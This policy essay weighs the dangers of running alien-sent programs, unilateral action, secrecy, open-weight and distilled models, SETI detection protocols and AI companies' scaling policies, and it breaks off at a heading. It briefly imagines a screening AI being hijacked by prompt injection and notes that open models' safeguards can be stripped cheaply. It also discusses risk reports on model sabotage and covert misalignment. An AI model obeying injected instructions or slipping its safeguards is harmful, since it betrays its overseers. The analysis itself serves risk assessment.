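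Turchin counts only human survival as a good outcome. Christiano thinks people should be happy for a successful alien AI to take over the Earth, because they could just as easily have been the aliens. He is reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance, choosing a policy as if he did not know whose place he would occupy. Imagine two civilizations, each with a 50 percent chance of building an AI that faithfully serves its makers. If a failing civilization always accepts the other's AI, each planet's chance of ending up with a faithful AI rises from 50 to 75 percent, although a third of those faithful AIs will serve the other civilization.

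Christiano also thinks that civilizations might be able to cooperate without any contact, because those that reason the same way can expect one another to reach the same decision. The reader who considered the message with a 10 percent risk similarly hopes that if people could commit to sending only friendly messages, they could infer that many civilizations in the same position had done so too. The reader isn't sure that this would be a good bargain, and a civilization that reasoned differently would ignore it.

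Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, is sceptical of Christiano's argument. One difficulty with it is that people who already care about aliens for their own sake, and then give them extra weight because of the veil of ignorance, may count the same moral intuition twice and end up too generous. When this objection came up in a discussion of AI systems with goals of their own, Christiano agreed that the two considerations partly overlap, but thought some double counting might be justified.

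The choice also depends on how good a future under an alien AI would be. If it would be worth a fraction *v* of a future that people made for themselves, a program with an even chance of being friendly is worth running only if the chance of survival without it is below *v*/2. Christiano considered a related case, in which people build an AI with the wrong goals and it flourishes in its own way. He guessed that this would recover about 25 percent of the value lost, but said that more thought might move the figure down to zero or above 90 percent. If the same range applies to *v*, the limit is 12.5 percent on his best guess but could be anywhere from zero to about 45 percent.

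The plan also requires that somebody is trying to help. In *Weird question*, Christiano (2018) offered a prize for settling whether astronomers would already have noticed a civilization halfway across the observable universe that was using a galaxy's resources to get our attention. Dai replied that aliens who could turn matter completely into energy would need only a thousandth of a galaxy's mass to run a beacon 54 times as bright as the Milky Way for ten billion years. A major sky survey should have detected it, although that survey covers only about a third of the sky. Christiano concluded that there are probably no undiscovered aliens worth looking for, so people who fear their own AI would be unwise to count on aliens to rescue them.

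### Waiting for humanity's own AI

In 2018, Turchin thought the best protection would be to postpone the search for signals until people had a strong AI of their own, which could screen messages much as antivirus software screens files. He expected the postponement to last a few decades. Alexander Panov told him that postponing the search would not work, and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin also thought a postponement unlikely, because so many enthusiastic and independent groups were searching.

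Eight years later, AI models write programs, find flaws in software and audit one another, so people have at least part of what Turchin wanted them to wait for. These models could help with the early stages of decoding, such as by translating alien code into readable form and predicting what each fragment will do. They also make bait less tempting, because people who can get an excellent battery design from their own AI need the aliens' design less.

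However, a screening AI has to understand the message, which exposes it to the senders' influence. A screener that had learned the senders' language could fall for a prompt injection and might end up serving them. The risk is lower because the senders would have no copy of the model to practise on. The people in charge could reduce it further by accepting only those statements from the screener that a short, simple program could check. Turchin concedes that humanity's AI might fall victim to an alien AI with millions of years of machine evolution behind it. He also thinks humanity's AI might forbid people to receive messages at all.

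"Strong AI" is also too vague a condition for ending a wait. A better model will probably appear within a year, so people could always find a reason to wait for it. They would do better to require that the screener pass a particular test. One team could hide harmful functions in programs for an invented computer, and another could count how many the screener finds. Suppose that it finds 58 percent, as the best tools did in the AuditBench experiments on AI models, and never raises a false alarm. If an alien program had an even chance of being friendly, a clean result would raise that chance to

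0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42) ≈ 70 percent

That would justify running the program if people had a 50 percent chance of surviving without it and nothing to gain from waiting longer, but not if they had a 90 percent chance. It also assumes that the senders hid their harmful functions no better than the human team did.

### Delaying an AI model

Developers deciding whether to train or release a new AI model have better information than the receivers of an alien program. They can see some of the benefits, because people have used earlier models and testers can use the new one. They can also measure some of what users lose through delay. Users still have the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the difference between the two. If a new model would save each of a million users ten more minutes a day, they would lose seven million hours in total over a six-week delay. Nobody can calculate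 as confidently how much harm the delay would prevent, so developers risk giving too much weight to the loss they can measure.

Suppose an AI company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve its security and alignment, while its smaller-scale research continues and its rivals don't stop. The delay might postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Two or three days would make little difference to governments or outside safety researchers who need more time. But the company would still have the full six weeks for its own security and alignment work, so the value of the delay would depend mostly on what its staff got done in that time. If useful capabilities were delayed by about as much as dangerous ones, the public would lose very little from the delay.

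The company might also pause the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improve. Tying the pause to a result rather than a date is sensible if the company decides beforehand how good the filters must be. Otherwise it could declare them good enough as soon as the delay became expensive.

Another possibility is to wait a fixed time, say 14 days, before using each new model for research into making AI more capable. This is useful only if people study the model during the wait. If they have a 10 percent chance each day of noticing a certain fault, they have a 1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 77 percent chance of noticing it within 14 days. They could still miss a fault that appears only when the model does capabilities research, because they are postponing that work.

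## Many recipients, secrecy and publication

Waiting helps only if everyone who could run the program waits. A signal from space reaches half the Earth at any moment, so more than one group can record it, but most of the calculations so far assume a single group of receivers making one decision. Turchin expects that if tens of thousands of people had an alien program, one of them would run it out of curiosity, even without bait.

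### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 100 groups have the program, that each has a 1 percent chance of running it, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them leave it alone is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance that somebody runs it. If *N* groups each go ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study decisions like this, where any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. In their model, each member estimates the step's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, each member has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the harmful step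 for a good one. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50 percent in a group of four and 97 percent in a group of 20.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

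Because of the curse, a widely copied program will probably stay unused only if each holder is very unlikely to run it. With 10,000 holders, each one's chance of running it would have to be below about one in a million to keep the chance that anyone does below 1 percent.

### Shared judgement and shared information

Real groups would read the same analyses and talk to one another, so their decisions would not be independent. This can greatly change the chance that at least one group runs the program, even if each group's own chance stays at 1 percent.

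| How the 100 groups decide | Chance that someone runs the program | Average number of groups that run it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 |
| In ten blocs of ten, each bloc acting together | 9.6% | 1 |
| The bait has a 10% chance of being persuasive; if it is, each group has a 10% chance of running the program | 10% | 1 |
| All together | 1% | 1 |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that anyone runs the program, but if one group does, more groups are likely to do the same. This helps when the program could destroy humanity the first time anyone ran it. It helps much less with an ordinary AI product whose total harm grows with the number of users, because the average number who run it is the same in every row.

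The senders could also raise *p* with good bait. If the bait raised each independent group's chance of running the program from 1 to 5 percent, the chance that someone ran it would be 99.4 percent. Fear of rivals could raise *p* further. One bait Turchin describes offers power over other recipients, and a government that suspected a rival of accepting might run the program just to avoid coming second.

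Sharing information should help, because an optimistic group that learns 99 others have refused has good reason to think it is mistaken. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that disclosure can itself be the action the groups disagree about. Groups that sent each other the program to compare their analyses would increase *N*. They could instead share their conclusions without the code, though a group that had found nothing wrong might not believe a warning it couldn't check.

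Groups that cannot communicate can still allow for the curse if each assumes that it is the most optimistic and asks whether running the program would still look wise. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value to be above zero, but that each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of the estimation errors. A simpler rule is to act only if a majority of those who could take the step would vote for it. These rules work only for people who want to serve the common good, so they wouldn't restrain someone who wanted power over everyone else.

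### When defiance does good

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, yet Daniel Ellsberg's leak showed the public how badly the Vietnam War was going. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have usefully offset an excessive respect for authority.

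In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives a more useful test, whether anything would catch the mistake later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even if other chemists would not, because many later trials exist to detect side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI belonged to all three categories. An alien program would also belong to all three, and a group that ran it on a networked computer would skip every later check.

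### Hiding the signal

If the danger grows with the number of recipients, an obvious answer is to limit that number. Turchin proposes that only the discoverers and a small group of trustees should know exactly where a signal comes from. They would not publish its full content, give it to other institutions or store it on an internet-connected computer. If the message turned out to be dangerous, an international agreement would forbid people to download it again or to own equipment that could, and a satellite would jam the signal.

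The ban on equipment would be very hard to enforce. Turchin says that a private dish one to three metres across might be enough to download a strong signal, and millions of households have a television dish of about one metre. The jamming satellite would have to transmit on the signal's own frequency, which would reveal that frequency to anyone who noticed the interference. Jamming also wouldn't affect copies already saved on disks.

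The same formula applies to secrecy, because any one trustee can leak. If ten trustees each have a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within ten years is again 63 percent. A leak isn't as bad as someone running the program, and a ten-year delay could be valuable if people used it to build better inspection tools. The curse can also work in reverse. If every trustee could destroy the only copy, a single pessimist could deprive humanity of a friendly library.

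A milder proposal is to review a message before publishing it. In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, Gertz (2016), a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, sees no valid reason to hide a detection from the public. But he would withhold the coordinates, mainly to prevent unauthorised replies, and give the data to a committee reporting to the United Nations Security Council. The committee would pass parts of the data to specialists. Linguists, for example, might study the message without learning where it came from. To show why a review might be necessary, Gertz gives the example of a message in perfect English that insults humanity and supplies the recipe for a self-replicating poison.

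A review would work well for that message, because a committee could recognise the danger by reading it. It would work less well for a large program, especially if each specialist saw only a fragment. Gertz also concedes that the coordinates would be hard to hide, at least in Western democracies, because many telescopes would have to confirm the detection. If the signal repeats, anyone who learned the coordinates could bypass the committee and receive it directly.

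### A war over knowledge

In 2020, Kenneth Wisian, a retired US Air Force general and geophysicist, and the anthropologist John Traphagan raised a different worry, that states might attack one another to control a message, even a friendly one. Wisian (2020) summarises their argument in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. Alien science could let one country dominate the rest. Communicating across interstellar distances takes large facilities with specialised staff, and Wisian supposes there are about a dozen of these. The US and its allies chose to attack far more sites than that in the Gulf Wars, so a superpower might think it could destroy everyone else's access and keep its own.

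Their paper recommends that radio telescopes adopt security like that of nuclear power plants and biological weapons laboratories, and that SETI scientists and their families receive protection. In his summary, Wisian also proposes binding treaties and international facilities that would send data to all their partners without interruption.

In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) reply that a state could gain such a monopoly only if nine conditions all held. The signal must come from one of the nearest stars, be meant as communication, and be intelligible and rich in information. It must be strong enough to carry that information but too weak for any but the largest telescopes to receive. A few exchanges must be enough to reveal new physics, and that physics must be powerful enough to let a state dominate the world but simple enough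 for people to apply quickly.

Wright and colleagues' objection about distance is very strong. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take more than eight years, and most stars that SETI searches are at least 200 light years away, so the wait would be at least four centuries. Rivals would have plenty of time to build their own telescopes. Wright and colleagues also doubt that new physics would be useful so soon. Medieval scholars could not have built a nuclear weapon from a translated textbook. A country nearly ready to apply an alien discovery would probably have rivals that were nearly ready too.

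Wright and colleagues also argue that it would be infeasible for anyone to monopolize reception. Search telescopes are expensive because they have to look in many directions and at many frequencies. Once people know where a signal is, they need only one narrow receiver and a dish that can point at one part of the sky. Wright and colleagues put the cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and say that the number of actors able to pay it is "huge".

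States might still fight over a monopoly they wrongly believed possible. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but think heavy security would make it worse, because guarding a telescope like a weapons laboratory would suggest that it had found something. They recommend that SETI scientists publish their raw data as soon as they can, so that others would notice if the data stopped, and that they teach officials why a monopoly would fail. They do support personal protection for the scientists, who might face harassment.

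For a message that contains only knowledge, the argument against secrecy is stronger. Secrecy would probably fail within a few years, and in the meantime it would encourage the suspicions that worry Wisian and Traphagan.

### Openness when the message may be hostile

Both sides are discussing rivalry over knowledge, and a hostile program needs far fewer of the nine conditions.

| Condition for a monopoly on useful knowledge | Does a hostile program need it? |
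|---|---|
| The source is nearby | No, because one transmission is enough |
| The message is intelligible | Only enough for people to run the program |
| The signal is too weak for small telescopes | No, and a stronger signal would reach more people |
| A few exchanges reveal new physics | No |
| People can understand and apply the physics quickly | No, because the program could do this for them |

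The comparison with medieval scholars also fails for a program that can converse. Unlike a textbook, an AI could teach its recipients the background they lack, or design things they could build without understanding them. Wright and colleagues allow that advanced AI might be an exception and give its recipients a lasting advantage, but they answer that people will probably develop such AI anyway, and that countries have managed similar technologies by cooperating, as in the ITER fusion project.

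Their figures for cheap receivers are worrying in this case. A huge number of possible receivers makes a monopoly impossible but also makes *N* huge. If the program is hostile, a careful monopolist would be safer for everyone than a thousand equal recipients.

They may, however, have overestimated how many people could receive the message, because they consider it unlikely that a signal would be readable with large telescopes but not small ones. If equally powerful transmitters are scattered evenly through space, most of those that people can detect will be distant and faint. A 100-metre dish collects about 1,100 times as much signal as a 3-metre dish with the same receiver, so it can detect transmitters 33 times as far away, in a volume of space 37,000 times as large. Only about one in 37,000 of the signals the large dish can detect would be strong enough for the small one. The owner of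 a small dish could combine repetitions of the message, but this would take at least three and a half years for a one-gigabyte program that repeats every 28 hours. A faint signal might therefore be available only to governments and large observatories for a few years, as long as none of them published a copy.

Publication has an advantage even if the program is hostile, because more readers are more likely to find the trap. If each of 100 groups independently has a 5 percent chance of spotting it, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one will. But a warning has to come before anyone runs the program, and everyone who might run it has to believe the warning, because a single reckless group is enough to cause the harm.

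The best compromise is probably to announce the detection, publish the pictures and plain text after a review, and withhold anything that could be a program. Announcing the detection would reduce suspicion that one state was hiding it. Rivals would still want the program, so observers from several countries would need to monitor the stored copy, an arrangement similar to Wisian's shared facilities. These measures would not protect anyone for long if a backyard dish could pick up the signal.

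### Models that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model with open weights lets anyone download its parameters. It deliberately creates many recipients and cannot recall their copies. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen compare these models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect a model to be harder to trace than equipment, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.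 They also say that removing a model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

The foreword gives a rare estimate of how long one developer's caution can delay public access to a capability. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company that made the comparison competes with Zhipu, though the US standards institute NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. If the comparison is right, withholding Mythos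 Preview kept such abilities from the public for about five months.

The chairmen's case is weaker on some other points. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is inconvenient but much easier than replacing a national telephone network. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the investigation in August with *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in which Chinese experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but the warning about costs is plausible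 because low prices are one reason American companies chose these models.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including recording which models a product contains, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models. Records would make it easier to find affected products if someone discovered a backdoor. American open models might reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall them either, and attackers could remove their safeguards just as cheaply.

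Openness also has safety benefits. Much of the evidence on subliminal learning and hidden objectives comes from open models such as Qwen and Llama, which any researcher can download, retrain and examine. Open models can also help defenders. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a Chinese model helped investigate the breach.

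Outside scrutiny is most valuable before a model's weights are public. While the model is closed, its developer can correct a fault for every user at once. Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it. Developers could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving researchers the weights under contract for a few months before release.

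### Copying a model through its answers

Even when a model's weights are private, competitors can copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to many questions. A September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month. According to the House chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

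Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

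On either account, a single American company would find it hard to control who has a dangerous ability. If Chinese developers progressed mainly through distillation, they copied abilities from the answers that American companies sell. Companies can make this harder. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which limits how much of a model's reasoning they can extract (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). If Chinese developers made most of the progress themselves, such defences will do less, because others can reach the same abilities without copying.

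### How many people have to be careful

The number of people who can run an artifact depends on how they get it and what they need to operate it.

| | Who can run it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alien signal, source known | Anyone with a small dish and a computer | Nobody |
| Faint alien signal, source known | Governments and large observatories, until one publishes a copy | Nobody, once a copy is public |
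| Open-weight model | Anyone with enough computing power | Nobody |
| Closed frontier model | Its developer, and customers on the developer's terms | Its developer, unless someone has stolen the weights |

A very large open model may need expensive hardware, which keeps out most individuals but not companies, governments or well-funded criminals. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. A closed model has many users, but they can do only what the developer's safeguards allow, unless they find a way around them.

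The unilateralist's curse can arise even with a few closed developers. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if five well-meaning developers consider a release whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. But developers can exchange test results and warnings without handing over their models, which gives them an advantage over the receivers of an alien program.

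## Protocols for scientists and for AI companies

A warning does most good if the people who receive it have already agreed what to do about it. Such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone holds a message or a model that they badly want to use. A protocol is a set of rules that people adopt in advance for this purpose, and five questions show how much it would restrain them:

- What triggers it?
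- Who decides?
- Who bears the burden of proof?
- What may nobody do while the decision is pending?
- What happens to people who break the rules?

SETI scientists have had a written protocol since 1989, and AI companies began publishing theirs in 2023.

### The Declaration of Principles

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) was mainly a defence against false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, radar and other human interference had already caused some, and publicity seekers might exploit the next one. Under the Declaration, discoverers would check a signal and tell the other parties to the agreement. None of them was to announce anything until they knew whether the evidence was credible. They would then tell the world, but nobody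 was to reply before international consultations.

The academy's SETI group replaced the 1989 text in 2010. The new version, which appears in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, required discoverers to publish "any detected information content of the signal itself". The 1989 text also called for openness, but it provided for a committee of experts to advise on releasing information to the public. The 2010 version described the experts' job as guidance and interpretation, without mentioning release.

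The current version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026 and has eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks for | Effect if the message contains a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate evidence | Independent checks by several organisations with different instruments | More groups hold the signal before anyone knows what is in it |
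| 2. Communication | Accurate answers to the media, clear labelling of speculation, protection for researchers | None |
| 3. Verification report | A prompt, full report to the public, scientists and the UN Secretary-General, including any detected information content | Discoverers would probably have to publish the program |
| 4. Archiving | Continued monitoring, and secure storage in at least two places, in a form scientists can use | Copies survive, and many people can study them |
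| 5. Data and frequencies | Tamper-proof records, "precautionary protocols", and international protection of the signal's frequencies | The signal becomes easier to receive |
| 6. Post-detection advice | A standing subcommittee with experts in science, ethics, law, social science and communication | Someone could advise on the program, though the list does not mention computer security |
| 7. Replies | Consultation through the UN and similar bodies, and no reply in the meantime | Nobody should answer the senders, but anyone may run what they sent |
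| 8. Ethics and law | Honesty, cooperation with ethicists and legal authorities, obedience to existing law | Only existing law restrains anyone |

The Declaration does not specify the "precautionary protocols" in Principle 5. The phrase appears beside a mention of tamper-proof records in a sentence about protecting the evidence, so it probably refers to preventing human interference with the data rather than guarding against harm from it.

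None of the Declaration's principles covers running received code. A group that sent no reply could build the senders' computer, run their program, connect it to the internet and converse with it every day without breaking the Declaration. Running the code is the faster danger, since a reply could not do any harm for years, yet it is unregulated.

Anyone who claims to have found aliens bears the burden of proof, but nobody has to show that a message is safe. The ban on replies is the only firm prohibition left, because the 2026 text replaces the old ban on early announcements with advice to label unconfirmed statements as unconfirmed.

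Even that prohibition is incomplete, because the 1989 text left the workings of the consultations to a future separate agreement, and the 2026 text does so again. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), which is still a draft, would open the consultations to every interested state and aim for consensus.

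### Thirty responses

*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes how the academy's SETI committee prepared the update. A task group began work in 2022. In spring 2025 it asked committee members for comments, and about 15 percent responded. In August it invited comments from more than 350 people, including early-career researchers and about 25 experts in space law, and received 30 responses to the main form. Over 70 percent of the 27 people who rated the draft gave it at least 8 out of 10.

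In announcing the new version, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) stated that the process had "involved" more than 350 researchers and practitioners. That figure matches the number of invitations, and fewer than 9 percent of those invited filled in the main form. The rest did not necessarily object, but their silence is weak evidence that the field has thought hard about what the text leaves out. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026), in *A new version of the SETI protocols*, report that the committee approved the new version by a very large majority of votes cast in a ballot that ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Also in January 2026, Garrett told Cooper that concern about harmful messages was legitimate.

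The Declaration is voluntary. The SETI League (2010), the first organisation to sign the previous version, noted that that version bound neither scientists nor their employers. The 2026 version has no signatories because the task group preferred to treat it as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field. Cooper (2026) adds in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the protocols cannot legally forbid anything. Garrett told him that the discoverer would probably be an astronomer looking for something else. Such an astronomer may never have read the Declaration.

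The academy can still fill the gap without another long revision. The preamble promises separate guidelines on best practice and a code of conduct, which the academy will update from time to time. The plans so far mention researchers' safety and communication with the public, and a rule on received code would fit there too.

### A ban on running received programs

Turchin's ban on following a message's instructions, running its programs or building its mechanisms would be such a rule. He was arguing against the 1989 text, which the 2010 version had already replaced when he wrote. His complaint applies even more strongly to the later versions, because they explicitly call for publishing the content.

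Groups would probably find a blanket ban easier to keep to than a policy of letting each group judge the risk for itself, though the latter sounds more reasonable. Bait from the senders can change a group's estimate of the risk. A ban does not depend on that estimate, so a better offer does not weaken the case for obeying it.

It also reduces the number of people who have to judge correctly. Suppose that a ban persuades 90 of 100 independent groups to leave the question alone, and that each of the other ten still has a 1 percent chance of running the program. The chance that somebody runs it falls from 63 percent to

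1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

Outsiders can also check compliance more easily. Computer records and witnesses may show whether a laboratory ran a program, but they cannot show whether its director honestly believed the risk was low.

But Turchin's wording is too broad. Taken literally, it forbids people to work through the arithmetic examples that teach the senders' language, since these are instructions of a kind. It also forbids them to unpack a compressed photograph with the senders' own routine. Scientists who had to break the rule to look at a picture would soon stop respecting it. A routine for unpacking pictures is usually short, even if the pictures are enormous, so people could read it, write their own version and predict what it would do. The ban could exempt only code that people understand well enough to rewrite.

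The ban on running alien programs also needs a way to lift it. Turchin describes circumstances in which a desperate humanity should run one. If the rules named nobody who could lift the ban, people who believed such a moment had come would ignore it. The ban on replies has lasted 37 years without a finished procedure, but no one has had a confirmed signal to answer. If an alien program were said to cure cancer, people would be pressing within days to lift the ban on running it.

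SETI scientists could adopt the ban now without giving anything up, because nobody has a message yet, but AI companies have had to write their rules while selling the product.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

A safety framework is a set of published rules specifying which safeguards an AI company must have in place, given its test results, before training or release continues. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

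In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and committed to making a positive case that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Under this rule, a developer that is unsure must add safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

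Anthropic first made serious use of the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help. It therefore released the model with filters against such requests and stronger protection against theft of the parameters, a package it calls ASL-3.

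OpenAI reasoned the same way in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, and in February 2026 it took this approach to the risk that GPT-5.3-Codex could be used for hacking.

This practice suits tests that establish only a minimum level of capability. Its cost depends on the safeguard. Suppose that a safeguard costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* if the model has the dangerous capability. It is worth adding if the probability *p* that the model has the capability satisfies

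*p* > *c* / *L*

A filter on questions about pathogens does little harm compared with an epidemic, so even a small *p* justifies it. A company loses far more from a long pause in development than from a filter, and if it gives its own losses more weight than the public's, it will require a much higher *p* before it pauses.

The practice also becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Without treating the threshold as crossed, the company took a less demanding form of the same precaution by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that crossing the threshold would have required.

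Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. It argued that if one company paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that the company could always revise them. A critic objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both points are fair. The old policy never bound the company as a law would, but a promise that lapses when competition makes it hard to keep gives little protection when people need it most.

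### Anthropic's present rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out disastrous sabotage, and one concerns automated research. For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The safeguards it added in May 2025 because of doubts about one model have therefore become permanent.

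For future capabilities, the policy no longer specifies a fixed list of controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, and instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one part of this argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that widespread, severe and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. The company bears the burden of proof, but its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether it has met that burden. If the case depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve.

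The threshold for automated research has already tested these rules. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, so effective growth is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, giving 81-fold growth (9²).

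*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what followed. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the company's report that the factor was 1.97, which in the policy's example means growth of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that the company had crossed it by November.

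On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that the threshold had been met. It based the declaration on what it expected from future models, and still did not consider its newest released model to have met it.

A developer that had to show it was far from the threshold could hardly have done so in July. Under the present policy, the threshold counts as met only when the company determines that it is, and that determination took almost four more months. But the policy also takes expectations into account, which is an improvement because measurements of progress lag behind the research that causes it. Anthropic has admitted that it did not notice a significant past acceleration until afterwards.

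Under the new policy, crossing the threshold obliges the company to do less than it did under the old one. The company plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds. It also planned to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal for biological weapons filters in October, ahead of schedule.

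None of this requires a pause. The policy commits Anthropic to delay as needed in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it has yet to match. In a close race with careless rivals, which is probably when people would most want a delay, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. The company can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it suspended general releases of new advanced models in November.

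Outside reviewers are the main check on the company's judgement, but the company has some control over what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did remove material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cutting most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal, but readers cannot properly check its reasoning.

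### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

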